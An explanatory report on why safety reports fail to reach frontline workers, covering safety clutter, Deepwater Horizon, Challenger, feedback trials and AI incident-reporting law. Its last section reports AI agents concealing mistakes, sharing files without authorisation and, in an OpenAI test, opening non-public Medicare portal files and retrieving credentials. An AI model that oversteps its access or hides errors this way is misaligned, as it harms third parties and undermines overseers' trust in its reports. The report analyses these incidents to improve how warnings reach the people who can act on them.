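Researchers use the term "safety clutter" for safety activity that takes time without making work safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) defines it as waste within an activity rather than a kind of activity. A pre-job briefing may be useful on one site but clutter on another, where the crew has already heard it twice.

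AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes a study based on three focus groups with 29 safety professionals and about 200 hours of observation on 11 construction sites. One participant spent more than 90 minutes every morning on overlapping forms before work could start. A supervisor described a crew that sat through identical hazard information at three meetings in one day for the same task. The researchers also found useful information that workers could not realistically get at because it was buried in complicated systems or among less important material.

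Clutter builds up because adding a requirement is easier than removing one. After an accident, managers can show they have responded by adding a page, but they get no credit for deleting one and may be blamed if something later goes wrong.

In Australia, crews doing high-risk construction work need a safe work method statement, which sets out the hazards of the job and how to control them. A consultant told Lim and colleagues that people add to these statements after every incident but never remove anything, so they grow to 20, 30 or 50 pages. An employers' representative said that nobody reads those of 60 or 90 pages. Companies had responded by adding a short risk assessment card that covers much the same ground.

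Workers don't read the statements because reading them takes too long. Another interviewee said that a subcontractor's worker may work for three contractors in a week. If each contractor has a 60-page statement and the worker reads a page every two minutes, reading all three takes six hours.

Duplicated rules can confuse even a worker who reads everything. One contractor repeated its rules for working at height across so many documents that a single change could require 20 updates. If someone misses one or two, the documents contradict each other and crews do the same job differently.

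These studies describe clutter well, but they don't measure how many pages workers read. Raheemy and colleagues say that a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries needs more evidence, and Lim and colleagues note that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposedly useless practices. Some of these may protect people in ways nobody has noticed. The best evidence on overload is still the King County study of messages to clinicians.

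### Boundaries between firms and departments

*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) examined the public inquiries into three disasters to find out how large failures of intelligence develop. Their common features included rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and "decoy" problems that distracted people from the real danger. The falling injury rates that reassured BP's executives about Texas City are a good example of a decoy.

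*Disaster Incubation*, an essay on Turner's 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, explains that he used "incubation" for the period when the causes of a disaster build up without getting anyone's full attention. During this period, several people may each have a piece of the information that looks harmless. On Piper Alpha, some workers knew a pump's relief valve was missing and others knew they needed that pump, but neither fact was alarming without the other.

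Reports are more likely to go unread when a job is split between companies. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes how the work on that well was divided. BP designed the well, Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton designed and pumped the cement. A Halliburton subsidiary monitored the well data, and another company looked after the drilling mud. In offshore drilling generally, the operating company knows the geology, while the contractor's crew controls the equipment that can shut the well.

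BP and Transocean each expected the other to supply the details of the negative pressure test. *Macondo Contractor/Operator Gaps Identified by CSB*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, reports the findings of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. BP described its test procedure as a broad guideline that the crew would fill in from their usual practice. Transocean said that BP was responsible for the detailed plans. The plan BP sent on 16 April contained no instructions for the test.

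Transocean also had a policy of writing standing instructions for its drillers together with the customer. In an advisory issued in the weeks before the blowout, the company said these instructions should highlight any time when a single barrier was holding back an underbalanced well. Each company could assume that the other would provide the instructions, and there is no evidence that the Deepwater Horizon crew had them.

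Information can also get lost within a single organisation, even when nobody hides it. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. Earlier flights had damaged these seals for years. The presidential commission indicated that NASA's middle managers had suppressed information. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, disagreed after working through NASA's records and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She blamed "structural secrecy", the way an organisation's structure affects where information goes and how people interpret it.

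Before each launch, NASA reviewed the risks at four levels. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the material was down to two pages, the discussion lasted ten minutes, and the ambiguous and contradictory data were gone. Outside safety regulators inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had defined it as serious.

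Strong wording also lost its force through regular use. NASA insiders read an engineer's 1985 memo warning of "catastrophe" as fairly routine, because the agency used the word as an official category for the effects of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same classification as the boosters. The commission saw the memo as a desperate warning.

Vaughan's case is mainly about information going up to managers rather than down to workers. Everyone concerned knew about the damaged seals, but the seriousness of the damage got lost. Her account is particularly relevant to summaries because a worker can receive a correct two-page version and still miss the doubt behind it. A single accident can't show how often shortening a report removes something important, though. CAIB, the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, again found organisational barriers to communicating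 critical safety information at NASA, but it drew on Vaughan's work, so its finding isn't fully independent.

### Lack of time, access or authority

Workers may be unable to use even a relevant, well-written report. One contractor told Lim and colleagues that people filling in work permits are under time pressure, so they make mistakes or don't fully understand the content. A union representative said site managers are judged on productivity rather than injuries. If so, a crew that stops to read makes it harder for its manager to meet targets.

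Safety information can fail to reach workers for ordinary reasons. Some workers on Australian sites depend on a translator, and one contractor said that the message doesn't get through when the translator is away. Similarly, a bulletin on an oil platform might be stored on a computer that only the supervisor can log in to.

Authority matters at the last of the six steps, when a worker has understood the danger and has to act. Vaughan quotes an engineer who told investigators after the Challenger accident that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." More information about the O-rings would not have given him the authority he felt he lacked. Similarly, Texas City workers who pointed out dangerous conditions were told that the unit couldn't be shut down.

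A formal right to stop work may not be enough if workers fear reprisals for reporting problems, as many of those interviewed on the Deepwater Horizon did. The evidence, mostly from interviews and surveys, shows that these obstacles exist, but none of it measures how much more workers would read or act on with an extra half hour or a clear right to stop the job.

### Liability and blame

A detailed account of a near miss can help another crew avoid the same mistake. But the company that wrote it may keep it confidential, or remove the details that would make it useful, because the account could also help a lawyer sue the company.

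The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council quote a Society of Petroleum Engineers report in which members said the drilling industry was generally unwilling to share all its errors publicly. Their reasons included potential liability, competition, problems with legal partners and unpredictable courts. Members of the International Association of Drilling Contractors thought that sharing information about near misses between companies was unlikely to work while legal liabilities existed.

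These admissions are useful, but companies that want less liability have an interest in making them. US airlines also face lawsuits, yet their pilots still report near misses through NASA's confidential scheme. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council found no equivalent for US offshore drilling. Liability probably makes sharing harder, but a confidential scheme can solve at least part of the problem.

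Fear of blame can also make documents longer. An employers' representative told Lim and colleagues that a business owner threatened with prosecution will naturally go to a lawyer, which results in paperwork meant to protect the company. A regulator said some companies keep outdated procedures because they worry about being held to account if they change one and an accident follows. Two union representatives described employers using the paperwork against workers after an accident, saying someone had signed a form incorrectly or broken a procedure. A worker who expects this may see the form as a legal trap and sign it without looking for useful information.

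### Westrum's three types

An organisation's culture might be the single underlying cause of fear, turf wars and unread reports. In *A typology of organisational cultures*, Westrum (2004) sorts organisations into three types by how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, people care most about power and may hoard or distort information. In a bureaucratic one, they follow the rules and protect their departments. In a generative one, they concentrate on the mission and want any information relevant to it.

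If a technician reports a stuck valve, a pathological manager tells him to keep quiet about it. A bureaucratic manager forwards the report to the maintenance department, which files it. A generative manager fixes the valve and asks whether other crews have the same model.

Westrum's typology is easy to recognise and has spread well beyond safety. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, from a research programme on software teams, presents his types in a table and describes culture as influencing how information flows. IT Revolution's *Westrum's Organizational Model in Tech Orgs* makes the stronger claim that culture predicts how information flows.

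But Westrum's typology doesn't measure culture independently of information flow. One row of DORA's table separates the types by how they treat messengers, whom pathological organisations punish and bureaucratic ones neglect. If an assessor calls a company pathological because it punishes messengers, finding that bad news is poorly communicated there largely repeats the reason for the label. Westrum acknowledges that information flow both influences culture and indicates it, so his types are useful for describing a company but only weakly explain why its reports go unread.

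Westrum's claim about accidents can be tested, because accident rates can be counted separately, as long as the assessor classifies the companies' cultures beforehand. An assessor who already knows about an explosion will easily see a pathological culture in the months before it. Westrum thought case studies and some systematic research supported a link between culture and safety, but that the evidence needed more work before anyone could consider it definitive. He also said that proof in medicine was hard to find.

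To test the claim about information fairly, outsiders would classify 50 sites by Westrum's types, using interviews about unrelated matters such as how managers handle a budget overrun. Other researchers, who didn't know the classifications, would then issue the same warning at each site and count the workers who could explain it a week later. The comparison of reporting rates at NHS trusts comes somewhat closer to this than most studies, but it found only a weak link between reporting rates and feedback, and it didn't measure Westrum's types.

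### Telling the causes apart

A company can learn more about what to change from looking for the pattern each cause of unread reports should produce than from hearing that it is "bureaucratic." The signs in this table follow from the mechanisms above, but no study has tested them.

| Main cause | What the company would find |
|---|---|
| Written for regulators and boards | Workers with plenty of time read the report and find nothing that applies to their next job |
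| Too many documents | Workers remember more of a report in weeks when fewer others arrive |
| Boundaries | One firm's staff know the warning, while contractors doing the same work beside them don't |
| Lack of time or access | Crews with quiet shifts and working logins know the warning, while other crews in the same firm don't |
| Lack of authority | Workers can explain the danger correctly but carry on with the job |
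| Liability and blame | The people involved describe details in private that are missing from the published version |

A lawyer may have softened the wording of Transocean's second advisory about Sedco 711, or an editor may simply have rewritten the earlier slides as a general notice. Only the drafts, or the people who wrote them, could show which explanation is right.

The causes also reinforce each other. Lim and colleagues point out that a contractor gains little by shortening its documents if clients' auditors still demand exhaustive evidence. A company that correctly identifies clutter as the reason its crews don't read might cut its documents by half, then have to restore the deleted material before the next audit.

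### Whether workers need to read the report

An unread report may not be a problem. Workers can be safe without seeing the report if a supervisor explains the danger, the crew practises dealing with it in a simulator, or an engineer designs it out.

The drilling rig Ocean Ranger sank in 1982, killing everyone on board. Its ballast control system, which keeps a floating rig level, had failed, and the operator wasn't properly trained to respond. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, the industry changed how it trained ballast operators, introduced simulators, and improved training in survival and in abandoning a rig. An operator trained this way learns the lesson of the Ocean Ranger even if he has never heard of it, and gets practice that reading the inquiry's report wouldn't give him.

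Crews can also keep each other informed about the current state of a system by talking. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that while aircraft land on a carrier, crew members talk almost constantly over several channels. Before each landing, the crew sets the arresting gear, the machinery that stops the plane, for that particular aircraft. They announce and repeat the settings, and people elsewhere on the ship listen in. Experienced listeners don't follow every word, but they notice quickly when something sounds wrong. The group's work on air traffic control similarly describes colleagues gathering at the radar screen when a controller gets busy and pointing out conflicts the controller may have missed.

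In both places, the person who needs the information gets it within seconds and can ask a question, which no written report could allow. But the researchers chose these organisations because they already had very good safety records, so the studies can't show that talk was the reason for those records, since less reliable crews might talk just as much.

The objection is right about many reports. A company that wants to know whether its crews are informed should ask what they know about the danger, not whether they read the bulletin. But somebody still has to read the original, because supervisors can't pass on warnings they never received and engineers can't design out faults they haven't heard of. Word of mouth also has limits that the carrier studies don't test much, since everyone works on the same ship and the same operations happen many times a day.

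Rare events are the clearest problem. If one rig in a fleet of 150 has a certain kind of serious near miss each year, the average rig will have one every 150 years, so most crews will never have one to tell each other about. Their conversations will reflect the many times when nothing went wrong. NASA's engineers and managers discussed the damaged O-rings before launch after launch, and each successful flight made the damage seem more acceptable. The drillers on the Deepwater Horizon also discussed an abnormal pressure reading, but none of them seems to have known enough to interpret it.

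Distance makes lessons harder to share, even when the events behind them are common across an industry. The crew of Sedco 711 could discuss their near miss with each other in person, but not with a crew in the Gulf of Mexico. Somebody had to write the lesson down or put it into training, and readers of a written version can't ask the crew questions.

New contractors may miss the conversation even when they are on the same site. They don't know whom to ask, may use different names for the same equipment, and haven't heard enough normal talk to notice when something sounds wrong. The carriers also had high turnover, but the Navy trained their crews continually and as a team. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council found that rig crews tended not to train together for well control, and that their emergency exercises consisted mainly of gathering at the lifeboats. A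 construction worker who changes contractors three times in a week has even less chance to learn from colleagues, and may have to rely on a site induction and the 60-page statement that nobody reads.

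## Experiments on giving workers safety information

Workers can read and understand a safety report without changing how they work. To test whether information changes behavior, researchers have to observe the work while giving the information to some workers and not others, or while giving it and then withdrawing it. Such experiments have mostly tested feedback on workers' performance, rather than the bulletins and incident reports that companies send to their crews.

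### Feedback in a food plant

Komaki, Barwick and Scott (1978), in *A behavioral approach to occupational safety*, studied two departments of a food manufacturing plant over 25 weeks. They listed the safe ways of doing each job so that observers could score what workers did. The researchers then explained these practices to the workers with visual examples and gave them frequent feedback on their performance. Later they withdrew the feedback.

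| Department | Safe performance before | With feedback | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 96% | 71% |
| B | 78% | 99% | 72% |

The two departments started the programme at different times. If the plant had hired a stricter manager in the eighth week, or if orders had dropped and given everybody more time to work carefully, performance would have improved in both departments at once. If each department improves only when its own programme begins, a plant-wide change is a poor explanation, because it would have to coincide with two different starting dates.

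The withdrawal of feedback makes a coincidence even less likely. New machines or growing experience might explain the rise, but they wouldn't disappear when the feedback stopped. The presence of observers can't fully explain the rise either, because they scored the workers in all three phases.

Judging by the fall, the feedback probably worked mainly by reminding and encouraging the workers, and much less by teaching them anything. They had presumably not forgotten within a few weeks which practices were safe. A company that explains a safe practice once and never mentions it again could easily lose most of the benefit.

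Results from two departments of one plant can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Workers getting feedback may also have been more careful when they saw an observer coming. The method suits tasks workers do many times a day, because an observer can't score how an operator responds to a gas leak that happens once in ten years.

*Safe behavior in the workplace* (1993) reports the same rise and fall in one department of a large manufacturing plant. Safe behaviour increased when a programme of feedback began, rose somewhat further when the programme added thanks for working safely, and decreased when both stopped. The employees' answers to a safety climate survey didn't change, so a company that relied on its survey would have missed the improvement.

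### Feedback to supervisors

Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, used random assignment, which the food plant study lacked. They worked with a company that built sections of large steel and aluminium structures and had 364 production workers in 26 teams. They randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback and left the other 13 as a comparison group.

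The feedback concerned how supervisors talked to their teams. Students telephoned seven to nine workers from each team at random times of the working day and asked about their last conversation with their supervisor. The workers rated how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor. A facilitator then spent 30 to 45 minutes with each supervisor in the feedback group, going through a bar chart of the team's average ratings. The supervisor could see the average for other supervisors in the group and chose a target for each bar. A second round of calls and another session followed six weeks later.

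Supervisors in the feedback group changed how they talked. Their workers' average rating for safety rose from 1.84 to 2.78, and the rating for speed fell from 2.27 to 1.41. In the comparison group, the safety rating rose only from 1.68 to 1.89, and the speed rating barely changed.

To see whether this affected the work, the researchers surveyed workers six to eight weeks before and after the programme. Two outside safety consultants also inspected every team's area at about the same times. The last column of this table shows the change in the feedback group minus the change in the comparison group.

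| Measure | Feedback group | Comparison group | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Safe behaviour, as workers rated their own (1 to 5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 | +0.21 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.92 to 3.44 | 2.67 to 2.71 | +0.48 |
| Safety inspection (1 to 10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 | +1.92 |

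The researchers also compared statistical models with and without a separate effect for the feedback group. Adding this effect explained a further 15% of the variation between workers' answers on safety climate, 18% on teamwork, 12% on workload and 8% on safe behaviour.

The inspection scores are the best evidence. Workers answer the safety climate questions about their supervisor, so a supervisor who has learned to mention safety more often will score better even if the work is no safer. Workers may also overrate their own behaviour. The consultants, however, judged how well each team controlled hazards such as fire and electricity, and they didn't know which teams were in which group. The difference of 1.92 points is large, about 1.6 times the typical spread between scores. But with only 26 teams, it could easily be much smaller or larger at another company.

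The study has other weaknesses. One supervisor chosen for the feedback group refused to take part because he was about to retire, so the researchers moved his team to the comparison group and replaced it with another, a small departure from random assignment. Zohar and Polachek also describe the telephone ratings as using a scale from 1 to 3, yet several of the average ratings for teamwork are below 1, which is impossible on that scale. Perhaps some workers could answer zero, but the size of the changes in teamwork ratings is hard to interpret.

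It is also unclear how long the improvement lasted. The researchers planned to return after a year but had to cancel because the company changed owners. The improvement lasted at least six to eight weeks after the programme, whereas performance in the food plant returned to its starting level. One possible reason is that the supervisors kept talking about safety every day, so the workers still got reminders after the researchers left.

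Ordinary workers in this study did not have to read a report. Each supervisor received a page of information, which affected workers by changing how the supervisor talked to them. Similarly, in the Swedish survey experiment, support at work improved only where supervisors alone received the results. This approach avoids several of the steps at which a bulletin can get lost, but it depends entirely on the supervisor, and a facilitator had to meet with each one.

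### Trials in health care

Health care researchers have run far more trials of feedback than industrial researchers have. In "audit and feedback", somebody measures how often a doctor or nurse follows recommended practice and then tells them the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* combines 292 randomised trials from searches up to June 2020. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of them. The trials mostly concerned prescribing and ordering tests.

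For 177 of these trials, the reviewers could compare how often people followed recommended practice with and without feedback. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. If a group of doctors made the recommended choice in 60 of every 100 prescribing decisions, an improvement of that size would raise the number to about 63.

The results varied widely. A quarter of the improvements were zero or negative, which would leave the doctors at 60 or below. Another quarter were 8.6 points or more, which would take them to about 69 or higher. The reviewers also calculated a mean improvement, giving more weight to larger trials. It was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), which would take the doctors to about 66 of the 100 decisions. The mean can be well above the median when a minority of trials have large effects, so the median is probably a better guide for a hospital that wants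 to know what a typical programme achieves.

Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate, meaning the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. The reviewers judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias. Many programmes also combined feedback with something else, most often education, so feedback may not account for all of the improvement.

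More trials haven't made the typical effect look larger. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* reports a median of 7 points for the 2003 version of the review, and *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports a median of 4.3 for a later version covering 140 trials. This doesn't show that feedback has become less effective, because each version covers a different set of trials. Doctors in the newer trials may have been doing better at the start, for example, which would have left them less room to improve.

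*Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* makes a more serious complaint, which is that researchers kept adding trials without settling when feedback helps most or how to improve it. The reviewers have tried to answer this by checking which features went with larger effects:

| Feature | Version with 140 trials | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Larger effects when a supervisor or colleague gives the feedback | Larger effects with a respected local colleague whom the recipient already knows |
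| Frequency | Larger effects when people get feedback more than once | Smaller effects with repeated feedback |
| Target | Larger effects with explicit targets | Larger effects when people compare themselves with top performers or a benchmark, but no clear gain from comparison with the average |
| Action plan | Larger effects with a plan | Larger effects with a plan, but no clear gain from having recipients help write it |
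| Format | Larger effects when feedback is both spoken and written | Larger effects with interactive formats than with only written feedback or a lecture |

In the latest version, feedback also had larger effects when it covered a person's own work instead of the team's, and when performance was poor to begin with.

The result for top performers makes sense. A technician who completes 80% of safety tests on time has little reason to change if the average is 75%, but might try harder after learning that the best crews manage 98%. Using comparisons has some support in industry too. In *Investigating the Impact of Specific, Global, and Social Comparison Feedback*, a study of 97 employees at a soft-drink bottling company, safe performance averaged 78% with feedback that compared workers with others and 68% with feedback that didn't.

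The change of sign for repeated feedback is a reason to interpret this table cautiously. Researchers didn't randomly assign most of these features, so the trials they compared also differed in other ways. A hospital may repeat its feedback because the problem is hard to fix, which would make repetition look harmful. In the food plant study, performance collapsed once the feedback stopped, which suggests that repetition helps. The latest review does not show that telling people once is better.

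Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback are more reliable. According to Cochrane, these trials support comparing people with their peers rather than with no one, and designing feedback so that people can easily see which problems matter most and act on them.

Feedback on individuals may be harder to use where workers fear blame. If a company tells each operator how many errors he made that month, he can lower the number by reporting fewer of them. The company should instead measure something he can improve only by working more safely, such as the share of valve tests he completes on time, and it has to check that the tests took place.

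### Road signs that count deaths

Information about danger can also make people less safe. For one week each month, Texas used to show the state's road deaths so far that year on electronic highway signs. Hall and Madsen (2022), in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, compared crashes near the signs in those weeks with crashes there in other weeks. They compared the same hours and days of the week and allowed for weather and holidays, according to The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper.

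Over the 10 kilometres after a sign, there were 1.35% more crashes in campaign weeks. The researchers estimated that actually displaying the death toll increased crashes by 4.5%. The second figure is higher because the signs didn't show the message throughout the campaign week:

effect of displaying the message = effect of a campaign week ÷ increase in the share of time on display

With these figures, the share of time would increase by about 1.35/4.5, or 0.3. If a stretch of road would normally have 1,000 crashes over some period, showing the death toll for the whole period would add about 45. Hall and Madsen compare this to raising the speed limit by three to five miles per hour.

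The researchers think the message distracted drivers with something upsetting to think about, and several results fit this. The increase in crashes was larger when the death toll was higher and on more complicated stretches of road. According to U of T News' *Highway death toll signs associated with more crashes, researchers find* (2022), only multi-vehicle crashes increased. A distracted driver is perhaps more likely to drift into another car than to leave the road. The increase also didn't persist after the campaign weeks, as the University of Minnesota's *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* reports, so there is no sign that the warning made people more careful later.

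Texas's transport department said there were "too many unknowns" to draw firm conclusions, according to *How safe are the electronic safety signs on Texas highways?* (2022). This is partly fair, because the researchers didn't choose the campaign weeks at random, and those weeks might have differed in some other way. But any such difference would also have to explain why crashes increased more when the number on the sign was higher. The department also told Texas Standard that it had stopped displaying death tolls some time earlier.

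*Messaging and Driving* (Cardazzi, 2021), written in response to an earlier draft of the Texas research, gives the finding some indirect support. It examined road signs in Virginia between June 2017 and March 2020. Crash risk was no different when signs showed safety slogans such as "Click-It or Ticket" than when they showed their usual messages, such as travel times. But signs that switched between two or more pages of text were associated with more crashes over the next three to five kilometres. Cardazzi estimates that these multi-page messages accounted for about 1.5% of all Virginia crashes in 2019.

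Cardazzi tested safety slogans in general, not death tolls, so this is not a replication, but the two studies are compatible. Madsen told The Gazette that Texas messages without a death toll didn't seem to have much effect either. The Virginia result also suggests that a sign can cause crashes simply by taking longer to read. Madsen and Hall wrote to propose further research to all 28 states that displayed death tolls, but none had replied when the newspaper spoke to Madsen.

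Drivers are an imperfect comparison for refinery workers. They read the sign while doing the dangerous task, at high speed, and can't stop to think about it. The number comes with no specific instructions. Most drivers have no supervisor to discuss it with, and nobody checks afterwards whether they drove differently. A technician who reads a bulletin before a shift has time to take it in, and a good bulletin gives specific instructions.

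But some workers are in much the same position as the drivers. An operator handling a flood of alarms, or a driller watching the pressure while replacing mud with seawater, also has to keep working while reading. A message about last year's deaths would probably do that operator more harm than good. The Texas result is therefore a strong reason to choose carefully when workers get a message, but it gives little reason to expect harm from one they read in a briefing room.

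### From trials to routine reports

The trials provide good evidence that feedback can change behaviour. Two very different kinds of factory experiment support this, and the health care trials show a modest average improvement across hundreds of comparisons. The trials provide weaker evidence that a company's monthly safety report works or that it leads to fewer accidents.

The evidence for routine reports is much weaker. A typical report covers a whole site, includes no comparison and leaves readers to work out what to do. Feedback in the more successful trials was about the recipient's own work, came from someone they knew and included a plan. In the health care review, even deliberate attempts at feedback often achieved nothing.

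Researchers running a trial also make sure the information arrives. In Zohar and Polachek's study, a facilitator visited every supervisor's office. Suppose a company copies the programme but emails the bar charts, and only a quarter of supervisors look at them. If those supervisors improve as much as the ones in the trial, and the others don't improve at all, the average gain in the inspection score falls from 1.92 points to 0.48. Supervisors who only get an email will probably improve by less.

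None of these studies tested whether reading about another crew's near miss changes how a crew works. A technician who gets feedback on his own valve tests can see that it is about him, while someone reading Transocean's advisory about Sedco 711 first has to decide whether it applies.

### Whether accidents fall

The evidence on accidents is weaker still. Komaki and colleagues report that the food company continued the programme and that its injury rate kept falling. *Reducing Industrial Accidents* describes a Louisiana factory that made sugar cane machinery, where injuries fell after a programme of meetings, goals, training and feedback. Neither result isolates the effect of feedback from that of other changes at the plant. Zohar and Polachek didn't measure injuries, and the health care review measured clinicians' behaviour rather than patient outcomes.

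Small sample sizes partly explain this gap. Suppose the 364 workers in the supervisor study would normally have three injuries per 100 workers per year, and feedback prevented a third of those injuries. Over a year, the comparison group would average about 5.5 injuries and the feedback group 3.6. Chance alone often produces a difference of two injuries between groups of that size, so the trial would probably miss a worthwhile benefit.

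Major accidents are far harder to study because they are rare. Suppose an oil platform has a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, and that better information would halve it. In a five-year trial of 200 platforms, half of which received the better information, researchers would expect 0.25 accidents in the group that received it and 0.5 in the other. There is a 47% chance that neither group would have any.

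Researchers therefore have to measure something more common, and the choice matters. A trial that counted how many workers wore gloves could be as misleading as the injury rates at Texas City.

A better measure would be a failure that has to happen before a major accident can. For example, a drilling company could have supervisors go through a near-miss advisory with each crew on a randomly chosen half of its rigs, and send the same document to the other rigs by the usual route. Observers who didn't know which rigs were in which group would then count how many crews wrote down the expected volumes and pressures before starting the pumps. With 150 rigs and a few such operations on each, the company could have an answer within a year, even if no blowout occurred.

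## AI incident reports and the people who run the systems

Companies that build AI models sometimes publish reports when a model does something harmful or unauthorised. In 2026, several of these reports described AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. Some agents had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Most of the people who could prevent a similar incident did not witness the original, as is also the case with near misses on drilling rigs.

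Three groups of workers could use this information:

- Developer staff train models and test them, sometimes with help from an outside firm. They can stop a test or disconnect it from the internet.
- Deployers' staff operate or supervise AI systems at the organisations that use them, such as an insurer whose agent handles claims. They can limit which files the agent may open.
- Professionals rely on the output, such as a doctor who reads an AI summary of a patient's notes. They can check the summary against the notes.

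The professionals fit the definition of a frontline worker least well, because many of them only read the system's output. But a doctor may be one of the last people who could catch an error in a summary before a patient gets the wrong drug.

In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the reports covered models that concealed mistakes and agents that shared files without authorisation. The doctor needs to know about the concealed mistakes, and the insurer's staff need to know about both problems. OpenAI said the reports don't show how often such behaviour happens, so the doctor can't tell from them whether to check every summary or one in 50.

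### What the law requires

AI incident laws mainly require companies to tell governments. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications, has to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days if somebody died and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses the system and spots a serious incident has to tell the supplier immediately, and then the authority. These duties have little effect for now, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

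The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, neither category clearly covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki.

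Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the most powerful models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report to the state.

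These laws require much less information to come back to workers. Under the EU Act, a supplier that corrects a faulty high-risk system has to tell its deployers. If a deployer reported the risk, the supplier has to investigate it together with that deployer. But the Act doesn't expressly require the deployer to pass the information on to the employee who supervises the system. Transocean's advisory of 5 April stopped at about the same point, within the company, and didn't reach the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

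California comes closest to requiring a reply. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. That is more than many hospital staff get when they report incidents. But the rule covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only concerns about catastrophic danger or breaches of the law. It excludes the staff of organizations that deploy the models, and may exclude a tester who notices a model behaving oddly.

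California also has to publish an annual summary that combines and anonymises the incidents. Removing identifying details may encourage companies to report more fully. But a tester at another company would need to know what kind of test went wrong, which a combined total can't show.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on research questions that it was supposed to answer from public statistics. One question was about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model had difficulty finding the answer and, without OpenAI's authorisation, opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical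 records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the files | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team had documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
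| Services Australia's security staff saw the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirmed the weakness and the agency took the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard | 19 September | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days instead of 83 because it counts from 18 June, the US date of the access.

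OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to tell the people who could secure the portal. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, since a false alarm would waste other people's time. But Services Australia's staff could have checked the weakness themselves in August if OpenAI had told them then. They confirmed it two working days after seeing the email, and the portal was offline that evening.

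OpenAI now seems to agree. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI had begun notifying affected parties immediately and updating them regularly.

OpenAI added a little more delay by writing to a mailbox where members of the public can send security tips. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said that staff checked it once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware. The email waited about 35 hours. This was a bad way to deliver an urgent warning, but a phone call on 10 September would have saved only a day and a half, while writing in mid-August would have saved about four weeks.

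The first warning also seems to have been wrong about credentials, such as passwords or access keys. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. In its statement of 28 September, as Gibson reports, OpenAI said that the model had retrieved credentials from the portal. Security staff who trust the email may not know to change them. An official had already repeated the email's reassurance about credentials in a briefing sent to the minister's office on 18 September.

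This is the main risk of reporting quickly, and it makes the updates Kwon promised essential. A correction has to reach everyone who acted on the original report, including people who heard about it secondhand.

Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in early 2026, heard about the incident even later. On 19 September someone in the minister's office suggested informing the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised", according to Information Age. This looks like what Rae and Provan call safety work, since the stated reason was to be ready for a question rather than to get the institute's help. One text message is weak evidence of anyone's full reasons, though, and the agency's security chief attributed the delay to his staff being busy verifying the incident and making the portal safe.

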